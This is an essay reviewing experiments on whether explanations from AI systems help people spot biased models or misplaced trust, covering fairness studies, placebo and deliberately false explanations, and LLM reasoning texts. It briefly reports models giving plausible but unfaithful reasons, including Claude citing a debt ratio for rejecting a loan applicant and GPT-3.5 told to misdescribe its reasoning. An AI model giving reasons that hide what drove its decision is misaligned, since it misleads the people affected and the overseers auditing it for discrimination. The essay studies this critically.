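- Demographic explanations gave the share of people in each category, such as an age band, whose outcome in the training data matched the prediction.
- Sensitivity explanations listed changes that would have reversed the prediction, so they were counterfactual explanations.
- Case-based explanations described what had happened to defendants with the same or similar details.

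Some participants saw a model trained on the original records. It added 0.177 to a person's predicted log-odds of reoffending if they were Black. Others saw a model trained on records that the researchers had altered to reduce racial bias. That model subtracted 0.036 instead.

Two of each participant's six defendants came from a small set for whom the original model failed the swap test on race. The set was small because a weight of 0.177 changes the prediction only when the risk is close to 50%. A Black defendant with a predicted risk of 52% has log-odds of 0.08. Swapping the defendant's race subtracts 0.177, which gives −0.097, or a risk of 47.6%, so the prediction changes. If the risk starts above about 54.4%, the same subtraction leaves it above 50%.

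Participants rated the original model as less fair than the altered one, and they gave lower fairness ratings when the defendant had failed the swap test. The swap test result affected ratings more with sensitivity explanations than with input influence explanations. A sensitivity explanation could state the result directly, for example that Nolan would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white. Participants given input influence explanations had to work out from the plus and minus signs whether race had changed the prediction.

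But the original model added 0.177 for every Black defendant, even when race did not change the prediction. In those cases, a sensitivity explanation would not mention race, so the model could seem fairer than it was.

Reactions also depended on people's existing views about using race. About a third of participants considered using race fair or neutral, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the altered one. Sensitivity explanations drew attention to racial bias only among people who already objected to using race. This result is less certain than the others because it appeared only after the researchers added participants' prior views to the statistical analysis, and each combination of model and explanation had only about 20 participants.

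### The same recommendations with different words highlighted

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the recommendation it came with. In the study, 600 people read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each belonged to a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for each correct answer. One group saw recommendations with no explanation. The other two groups also saw the words that LIME had picked out as important, each from a different model. One model used job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife".

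Both models made the same 14 recommendations, so the two groups differed only in which words they saw highlighted. Eight recommendations were right, and the six errors followed gender stereotypes. The models misclassified three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw job-related words rated the model's fairness 3.53 on average, while those who saw gendered words rated it 2.54. The people who saw gendered words were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model's recommendations, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the McCombs School of Business at De-Arteaga's university. People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest.

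The extra overrides did not improve accuracy, because people rejected good recommendations along with bad ones. Accuracy averaged 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words. These differences were not statistically significant.

Errors did fall more evenly on men and women when the explanations highlighted gendered words. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers but only 21.9% of male professors, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words increased it. De-Arteaga says in the university's summary that explanations do not lead people to "make better quality decisions or fairer decisions". The claim about fairness is too strong for the group that saw gendered words highlighted, at least by the study's measure.

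However, the gap can shrink even if people haven't found the model's mistakes. Suppose a model labels 20 women as teachers and 20 men as professors, and half the people in each group are really professors. It misjudges all 10 women professors and none of the 10 men professors, a gap of 100 points. If a reader overrides 40% of the labels at random, in equal proportion for each sex and true occupation, six of the women professors and four of the men professors will be misjudged. The gap falls to 20 points, but accuracy stays at 50%. In the experiment, people who saw gendered words became more likely to change a woman's label from teacher to professor, whatever her real job.

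The experiment also shows that a company could raise users' average fairness rating by one point just by highlighting job-related words instead of gendered ones, without changing any of these recommendations.

### Gender and women's colleges

Most people recognise "wife" as a gendered word, but proxies for gender are often less obvious. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared obvious and less obvious signs of gender in a lending experiment. The researchers asked 350 people to predict, with a model's help, whether loan applicants would repay on time. The loans came from the lending website Prosper, but the researchers gave each applicant an invented gender and made late repayment more common among women.

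Some participants saw each applicant's gender and others saw the applicant's university, depending on which their model used. Several of the universities were women's colleges, so university was a proxy for gender. Every participant judged five women and five men in the first round. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time, so its acceptance rate was 40% for women and 60% for men, a ratio of about 0.67.

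The researchers did not mention fairness before or during this round. About 60% of the participants saw a bar chart showing how much each detail had counted for or against the applicant. The chart had these effects, compared with seeing only the prediction:

| Measure | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness of the model | Fell | No significant change |
| Participants' acceptance of women | Fell | Fell |
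| Women's acceptance rate relative to men's | Fell | Fell |

The charts helped people notice the bias only when gender appeared in them, but they made people's own decisions less fair whether or not it appeared. With or without charts, participants still treated women more equally than the model did on its own.

The charts also raised accuracy, but that alone doesn't justify following the model. The researchers had built the link between gender and repayment into the data, so agreeing with the model about women was partly bound to improve accuracy.

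Participants' comments suggest how people come to accept a proxy. Without charts, people judged universities by their own impressions, and one said they had never heard of Kenyon College. With charts, they took their opinions from the model. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Because the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings, this opinion probably came from the chart.

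### A diagnostic model biased by age

These participants were members of the public, and professionals might be better at spotting bad reasoning in their own field. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

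The clinicians judged two cases without a model and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps for the patients' chest X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and the explanations highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

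Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate with the biased models than those who did not. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have slightly reduced accuracy, had no effect, or recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased models. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would still be less accurate than they were without the model.

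Bone density tends to fall with age, so those heat maps pointed to a proxy for age. To catch the bias, a clinician had to work out that the marked area showed thin bone, remember that thin bone is not a sign of pneumonia, and guess that the model was using it to tell the patient's age. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. The study mainly measured diagnostic accuracy, which doesn't show whether clinicians missed the bias or noticed it and still followed the model.

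### Looking for forbidden features

In the experiments with the public, people seem to check an explanation for features they think a model should not use, then call the model unfair if they find one and assume it is fair if they don't. Schoeffer and colleagues call the underlying idea "fairness through unawareness", the belief that a system is fair if it does not use information that plainly reveals a protected attribute.

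This check can mislead readers about the lender's postcode models. Many would probably accept the original rule because its explanation would include only where applicants live. They would probably object to the revised model for using group membership, and its explanation would not show that doing so had closed the gap between the groups.

Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people became more willing to accept sensitive features after learning that the features made a model more accurate or evened out its errors between groups. Feature-based explanations don't show these effects, which may be part of the reason readers look for forbidden features instead.

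The account does not explain why participants in the lending experiment accepted fewer women even when the chart showed gender counting against them. Noticing a bias is easier than correcting for it. Suppose a chart shows +0.3 for an applicant's occupation, +0.2 for loan size and −0.7 for being a woman. The total is −0.2, so the model predicts late repayment. To ignore gender, a reader has to remove that bar and add the others, which gives +0.5 and the opposite prediction.

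Some participants tried to ignore gender. Others did not subtract its effect, even after the researchers had told them about the bias. Goyal and colleagues describe one who agreed that a woman would repay late because she seemed to have more negatives than positives, although the positives would have outweighed the negatives without gender. They suggest that explanations may help people rationalize an unfair prediction instead of challenging it. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people who had seen explanations kept making less fair decisions after the researchers removed both the explanations and the predictions.

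### More information and written reasons

A fuller explanation does not necessarily help people see that a model is unfair. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), about 80 people evaluated an unfair model in one of three conditions. In the two conditions with the most explanatory information, a larger share of people rated the model as fair, and a smaller share correctly identified the unfairness, than in the third. One participant called the model fair because it had "no racial or gender bias".

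These differences are only suggestive. The researchers asked four questions about fairness, and average ratings differed significantly between the conditions on only one, fairness with respect to race (p = 0.035). That difference would not be significant after a standard correction for asking four questions, which requires a p-value below about 0.013.

The reasons a language model gives could be even harder to judge. A bar chart explaining a model that uses gender at least includes a bar for gender, but a reader looking for forbidden features in Claude's reasons for rejecting the janitor would have found none.

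There is some evidence that people accept such reasons. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who classified news with a language model's help relied on it more when they saw its explanations. But the study was not about fairness, and it showed the model's label and explanation together, so it cannot separate their effects. A direct test would give two groups the same biased loan decisions, show the stated reasons to only one group, and compare how often each group overrode the decisions that the applicant's ethnicity had changed.

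### Telling people which proxy to watch for

People may do better when they know what to look for, like the annotators whom Wang and colleagues asked to rate racial bias. The lending experiment tested the effect of such knowledge more directly. After the first round, Goyal and colleagues told everyone that the model's acceptance rate for women was only about 65% of its rate for men, which fails the four-fifths rule. Some of the participants who saw universities also learned which colleges were associated with women. The rest read only a general warning about proxies, with the example of postcodes and race. Everyone then judged another ten applicants. For participants whose model used universities, the results changed as follows between the two rounds:

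| What people learned | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's bias | No significant change | Model rated less fair, decisions fairer |
| The bias and the link between colleges and gender | Model rated less fair, decisions no fairer | Model rated less fair, decisions fairer |

This is good evidence that explanations can help people who already know about a bias. Information about the women's colleges alone did not make decisions fairer. When people also had the charts, they could see how heavily a college had counted against a particular applicant, and they accepted more women. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point when they had both the charts and the full information.

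Practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because people without charts had the same practice and their decisions did not become significantly fairer. But practice with the charts may have contributed, since every group in the second round was told about the bias.

A more serious limitation is that people's decisions were no fairer in the second round, with charts and full information, than in the first round, with neither, although they were better at recognising the bias. Suppose participants accept women at 0.85 of the rate for men when they see only the predictions. If charts lower the ratio to 0.75 and information about the bias brings it back to 0.85, the information has only undone the harm that the charts did. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend the combination for helping people notice a proxy, and as a safeguard where people are going to see explanations anyway,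 but not for anyone whose main aim is fairer decisions.

Some participants also found the information hard to use. A few could not remember which colleges were for women. One person, who had heard only about the bias, suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to tell from the chart whether the prediction was discriminatory. Another thought that if the AI was discriminating, it probably had a good reason.

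Someone also has to discover the bias and the proxy before anyone can disclose them. Goyal and colleagues accept that fixing the model would then be better, but they see a use for disclosure when a lender cannot fix it, for example because the model belongs to another company and the lender can only access it over the internet.

Explanations can instead address a recommendation's fairness from the start. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations based on formal definitions of fairness. In an online experiment, 48 people made parole decisions on their own, with an AI's recommendations, and with both recommendations and fairness explanations. The study found that the fairness explanations made people's decisions fairer. It needs repeating with more people, but the approach is promising because readers do not have to infer unfairness from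 a list of features. If it works, that would support telling people about a model's fairness directly, but it would not show that they can detect discrimination in ordinary explanations.

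## Whether people trust explanations that do not reflect the model

An explanation can also fail its readers by misdescribing the model. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because its model predicts that she will not repay, and the letter gives her high debts as the reason. The prediction may be right or wrong, and it may or may not have been her debts that lowered her score. She would get the same letter in all four situations:

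| | Her debts lowered the score (faithful explanation) | Her postcode lowered the score (unfaithful explanation) |
|---|---|---|
| She would not have repaid (right answer) | Right, for the stated reason | Right, but for another reason |
| She would have repaid (wrong answer) | Wrong, for the stated reason | Wrong, and for another reason |

Researchers have to compare the rows of this table to learn whether explanations help people catch mistakes, and the columns to learn whether people trust false explanations. Most studies compare only the rows, but other writers cite them for claims about the columns. For example, Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that an explanation's plausibility can hide its lack of faithfulness, and they cite two studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. They acknowledge, however, that a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation.

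### Explanations without content

People sometimes respond to the mere presence of a reason. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had a researcher ask people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 93% if given the empty reason that the researcher had to make copies, and 94% if told that the researcher was in a rush.

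Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on software. They asked 30 people to plan meals with an app for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app used the mother's details to calculate her calorie and nutritional needs, and saw how certain it was about each recommendation. These were the results for each group of ten:

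| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations worked nearly as well as the fuller ones, although only three people who saw them strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with six who saw the fuller ones. The groups were so small that the results can only suggest an effect. If explanations made no difference to the choice of lunch, a split as uneven as zero against four would still occur by chance nearly 9% of the time.

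This experiment doesn't belong in any cell of the table, because there was no model. The researchers simulated the app and made up both the recommendations and the fuller explanations. The study compares explanations that have content with explanations that have none, and it shows how easily people can feel that they understand a system. Eiband and colleagues suggest that future experiments include a group with empty explanations. Otherwise, researchers may attribute an effect to an explanation's content when any explanation would have had the same effect.

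The effect may be weaker when more is at stake, as it is for someone refused a loan. When the request at the photocopier was larger, people paid more attention to the reason, and an informative reason worked better than an empty one, as Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) point out in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*.

### Deliberately false explanations

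In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. GPT-3.5 had written the headlines with various kinds of explanation. For some headlines, the researchers had told it to give a deliberately false account of its reasoning.

When people rated the responses one at a time, the false explanations did not significantly reduce trust. Most people somewhat or strongly agreed that they trusted the assistant, whatever the explanation. When they ranked the responses side by side, they put the false explanations below the ordinary ones, but above a response that only claimed the assistant had thought deeply. Rating responses one at a time is closer to normal use, since people rarely see several explanations of the same answer.

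However, Sharma and colleagues did not check which explanations were faithful, and they acknowledge assuming that the ordinary ones were. If a model cannot describe its own reasoning accurately, it cannot be relied on to give a false description of it, so some of the "false" explanations may have been no less accurate than the others. People may have ranked them lower only because they fit the headlines less well. The study also provides no evidence about the rows, because a headline is neither right nor wrong.

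*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) reports that misleading explanations can persuade people to trust a model they should not trust, based on a study with experts in the relevant field.

Plausible but false explanations do not always win people over. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. People who saw "bogus" explanations of an AI's predictions, which were plausible but did not reflect the model, were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. Participants mostly kept to their own intuitions. It is easier to rely on intuition about pop songs than about credit risk, and a stated reason gives people something to disagree with. The study did not include accurate explanations for comparison, so we cannot tell whether people reacted to the falsehood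 or would have resisted any explanation.

### Random words and decisive words

Papenmeier and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that cover all four cells. People judged whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, then judged the same tweets again while seeing a model's verdicts. Each person saw verdicts from one of three models, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some people also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the verdict or words picked at random.

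The researchers checked that the decisive words were faithful by giving each model only those words. It reached the same verdict as on the whole tweet at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% for random words. The 286 people with valid results then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model's accuracy | Decisive words | Random words | No words highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
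| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The model's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. Highlighting random words significantly lowered trust in the 76% accurate model compared with no highlighting, while highlighting decisive words did not. With the 97% accurate model, people gave the same trust ratings whether the highlighted words were decisive or random.

Their behaviour was different. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct judgement to follow the model's wrong verdict. With the 97% accurate model, people did this in 36% of possible cases when they saw decisive words, 17% when they saw random words and 6% when they saw none. The faithful explanations therefore misled people most. These percentages are rough because the model gave each person only about one wrong verdict to follow, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of this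 measure ambiguous.

The random words were also implausible as explanations. A highlighted "the" looks odd, whereas a highlighted insult looks sensible even if it had no effect on the model's output. The study shows that people sometimes notice nonsensical explanations. As Papenmeier and colleagues point out, it does not show whether they would notice a false explanation that made sense.

Implausible explanations can also lead people to underrate a good model. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A faithful explanation could have the same effect if the model's reasoning is unfamiliar to people.

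### An explanation from a different model

Language models can easily produce plausible explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on high-school graduates who could follow the subject but probably could not check the answers themselves. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned a bonus of $0.25 for each answer they judged correctly.

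The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- Answer only: people saw R1's answer without any explanation.
- Reasoning text: they also saw R1's full chain of thought.
- Summary: they saw a shorter version of that text by another model, GPT-4o-mini.
- One-sided explanation: they saw an argument that the answer was right, written by a third model, DeepSeek V3.
- Two-sided explanation: they saw V3's reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

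After each problem, people who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. These are the shares of responses that said yes:

| Explanation | Helped them understand how the model reached its answer |
|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 64.0% |
| Reasoning text | 56.5% |

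DeepSeek V3 had not produced the answers and wrote its explanations independently of R1's reasoning, so they could match that reasoning only by chance. Yet people found its one-sided explanations the most helpful account of how R1 had reached its answers, and R1's own text scored lowest. R1's text may also have been unfaithful, since other models' reasoning often omits what influenced them, but it was at least part of the process that produced the answer.

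The style of the texts probably explains much of the difference. For one calculus problem, R1's text gives a standard rule, derives it again to check it, and spends several lines on the required output format after reaching the answer. V3's explanation reads like a worked solution in a textbook. Both use the same method, so V3's text happens to be a fair guide to R1's working here, but a reader who saw only V3's text could not have known that. Some people may also have thought the question was whether the text helped them understand the problem, and a tidy solution is more helpful for that.

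The gap of 26.5 points is large enough to take seriously despite the small sample. Each person's eight responses are not independent, but even if each person counted as one observation, the gap would be about twice its standard error.

### What the false-trust figures show

Palod and colleagues also measured how often people were wrong to accept an answer. They define

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

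For example, people who saw the reasoning text accepted 75 of every 100 right answers and 54 of every 100 wrong ones. Their false trust was therefore 54/129, or 41.9%. The full results were:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
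| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning text and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The table does not support this claim for reasoning text, which raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers about the same. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of both, but by much more for right answers (13.6 points) than for wrong ones (3.8 points).

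People judged 60.4% of answers correctly whether they saw the two-sided explanation or the reasoning text, although the abstract also describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues mention this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. That may be correct, but the study set out to examine people with limited knowledge.

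All of these differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements by about 25 people. The rise from 60.4% to 75.0% would be about 2.2 standard errors if all the judgements were independent, but each person made several, so the evidence is weaker than that. The fall in accepted wrong answers with two-sided explanations, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is about one standard error, which chance could easily produce.

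False trust also depends on how often the model is right, which the researchers fixed at half the time. If people kept the same habits with a model that was right 90% of the time, false trust would be about 7% with the reasoning text and 9% with the answer only. A company could therefore report much lower false trust than this study found, even if its users were no better at spotting mistakes.

Results also varied with how well people knew the problem. Among those who said they could not solve it, judgements were right 58.9% of the time with the reasoning text, 56.7% with two-sided explanations, 51.2% with one-sided explanations (little better than chance) and 46.7% with the answer only. Of the three kinds of explanation, the one-sided kind, which people rated most helpful, therefore gave the least help to the people who most depended on explanations, although these subgroups are small.

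Finding the reasoning text helpful was also a poor sign that an answer was right. When people said the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they said it had not helped, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time.

### Misreading the model's own text

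Even if a model uses its reasoning text, readers may misunderstand how. To test this, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took two models' reasoning text for simple arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence meant something different, they concluded that the model had depended on the missing one. They then showed 80 people the text with four earlier sentences marked and asked which one the later sentence depended on.

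People chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. In one example, a man runs several 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct choice was a filler sentence about breaking the problem down step by step, because without that sentence the model wrote a different one next. A more obvious choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the distance.

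Removing the restatement may have changed nothing because the model could still get the distance from the original problem, so this result is less damning than it looks. The test identifies the sentences that the model needs to produce the next one, but the information in that next sentence may have come from elsewhere. Still, readers could not predict what would happen when a sentence was removed, and they would need to predict this to judge which stated reasons mattered. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) adds that even a faithful trace can make it hard for people to find an error or decide how much to trust the answer.

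### Accepting wrong answers

Much of the evidence that explanations mislead people concerns cases where the AI's answer is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied people working on three tasks with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Working with the AI improved their results, but explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

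*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with language models, according to Palod and colleagues. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers, presumably because they alerted readers to a problem.

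Both studies cover the two rows of the table but do not separate its columns. They show that a reader may accept a wrong answer because it comes with an explanation, but not whether an unfaithful explanation would have made the reader more careful or a faithful one would have made the reader safer. In principle, a faithful explanation could be just as persuasive, as the decisive words in the tweet experiment were.

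### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) challenges the conclusion that explanations cannot stop people from following wrong advice. It argues that the outcome depends on how much effort it takes to do the task alone and how much it takes to check the explanation. It also presents evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without added measures that force people to think harder.

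Suppose a fifth of a model's answers are wrong, and accepting a wrong one gives a loan officer ten minutes of extra work later. Checking every answer would save her an average of two minutes of later work per answer. Checking is therefore worthwhile if an explanation lets her do it in 30 seconds, but not if the explanation takes five minutes to read. On this view, people who follow wrong advice may be responding sensibly to explanations that take too long to check.

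In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only if it lets them verify the answer, and that spelling out the AI's reasoning is not enough. Suppose a model reports that an applicant's monthly debt payments exceed a third of her income. If the explanation lists the payments, the loan officer can add them up. But if the model predicts that the applicant will miss a payment next year, no list of reasons will let the officer verify that today. Fok and Weld believe that for most tasks, no method of explanation allows verification, which would explain the disappointing results of many experiments.

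Making a model's claims easier to check may not change how much people rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that answers questions about research literature by showing a language model's claims beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported significantly less trust in the model with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the interface looked trustworthy, which offset people's doubts about the model.

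The two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested are another attempt to make readers check the model's answer. Their value depends on the quality of the opposing arguments. For the calculus problem, which R1 answered correctly, V3's reasons for doubt were mostly possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve a total. Readers who could do the calculus could quickly dismiss these, but other readers could not tell whether R1 had made them.

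### Usefulness without faithfulness

An explanation does not have to be faithful to help people check an answer. A student can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, and V3's explanation of the calculus problem would be just as good if R1 had guessed. Jacovi and Goldberg's invented highlighting program likewise helped users without reflecting the model's reasoning.

The experiments modestly support this claim. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who thought they could solve a problem with more time judged 61.0% of answers correctly when they saw a one-sided explanation from V3, compared with 47.4% when they saw only the answer. These people knew enough to evaluate an argument. Those who said they could not solve the problem gained much less, which is what we would expect if the benefit comes from checking the argument.

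Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a language model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of its reasoning. A model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to her. But they also hold that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". These positions are compatible if the need for faithfulness depends on what the reader is going to do. The doctor can compare the evidence with the patient's symptoms and test results, so it doesn't matter what led the model to present it. But a refused applicant who wants to change the model's next decision needs to know what led to the first one. If her letter gives her length of residence as the reason when her postcode lowered her score, she may wait ten months and be refused again.

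### Why discrimination is different

Someone looking for discrimination also needs to know what caused the decision, and they cannot learn this by checking the argument for it. Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants whose debt payments exceed 45% of their income, but sets the limit at 40% for members of group B. Among applicants between the two limits, it approves all 100 from group A and refuses all 100 from group B. A language model then writes the refusal letters. Each letter correctly states the applicant's payments as a share of income and says, also correctly, that borrowers at that level often fall behind.

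A reviewer who checks the 100 letters against bank records will find no errors. The explanations are relevant and easy to verify, so they meet the standard that Fok and Weld set. Yet all 100 refusals would become approvals in a swap test. The argument in the letters applies equally well to people who got a loan, as did the debt ratio that Claude gave as its reason for rejecting a loan applicant.

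Two-sided explanations would not solve this problem. They might also include the fact that most borrowers at this level repay, and the reviewer might then overturn 30 of the refusals. The other 70 people would still have been refused because of their group, and she could not have learned this from the arguments for and against.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* illustrates how true information can hide the cause of a model's predictions. In its experiment, people judged whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, with help from a model that used only race and gender. The model predicted that Black men would fail and that everyone else would pass. The explanations contained no false figures. One version gave the model's accuracy as 93.7%, without mentioning that predicting a pass for every candidate would have been right 94.8% of the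 time. The fullest version also showed the candidate's grades and other details that the model ignored, as well as three similar candidates from the data. It gave those three candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

People who saw the fullest version agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and reported more trust in it than people who saw the least information. Only three of the 83 participants showed any understanding of what drove the predictions, and none described it fully. People needed to know which of the displayed facts the model had used, and checking the facts would not have helped because they were correct.

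An unfaithful reason can still help expose discrimination if an auditor can compare it with decisions about other applicants. The auditor can treat the stated reason as a rule and look for people who broke it and still got a loan. If the letters to group B imply that payments above 40% of income lead to refusal, the 100 approvals in group A contradict them.
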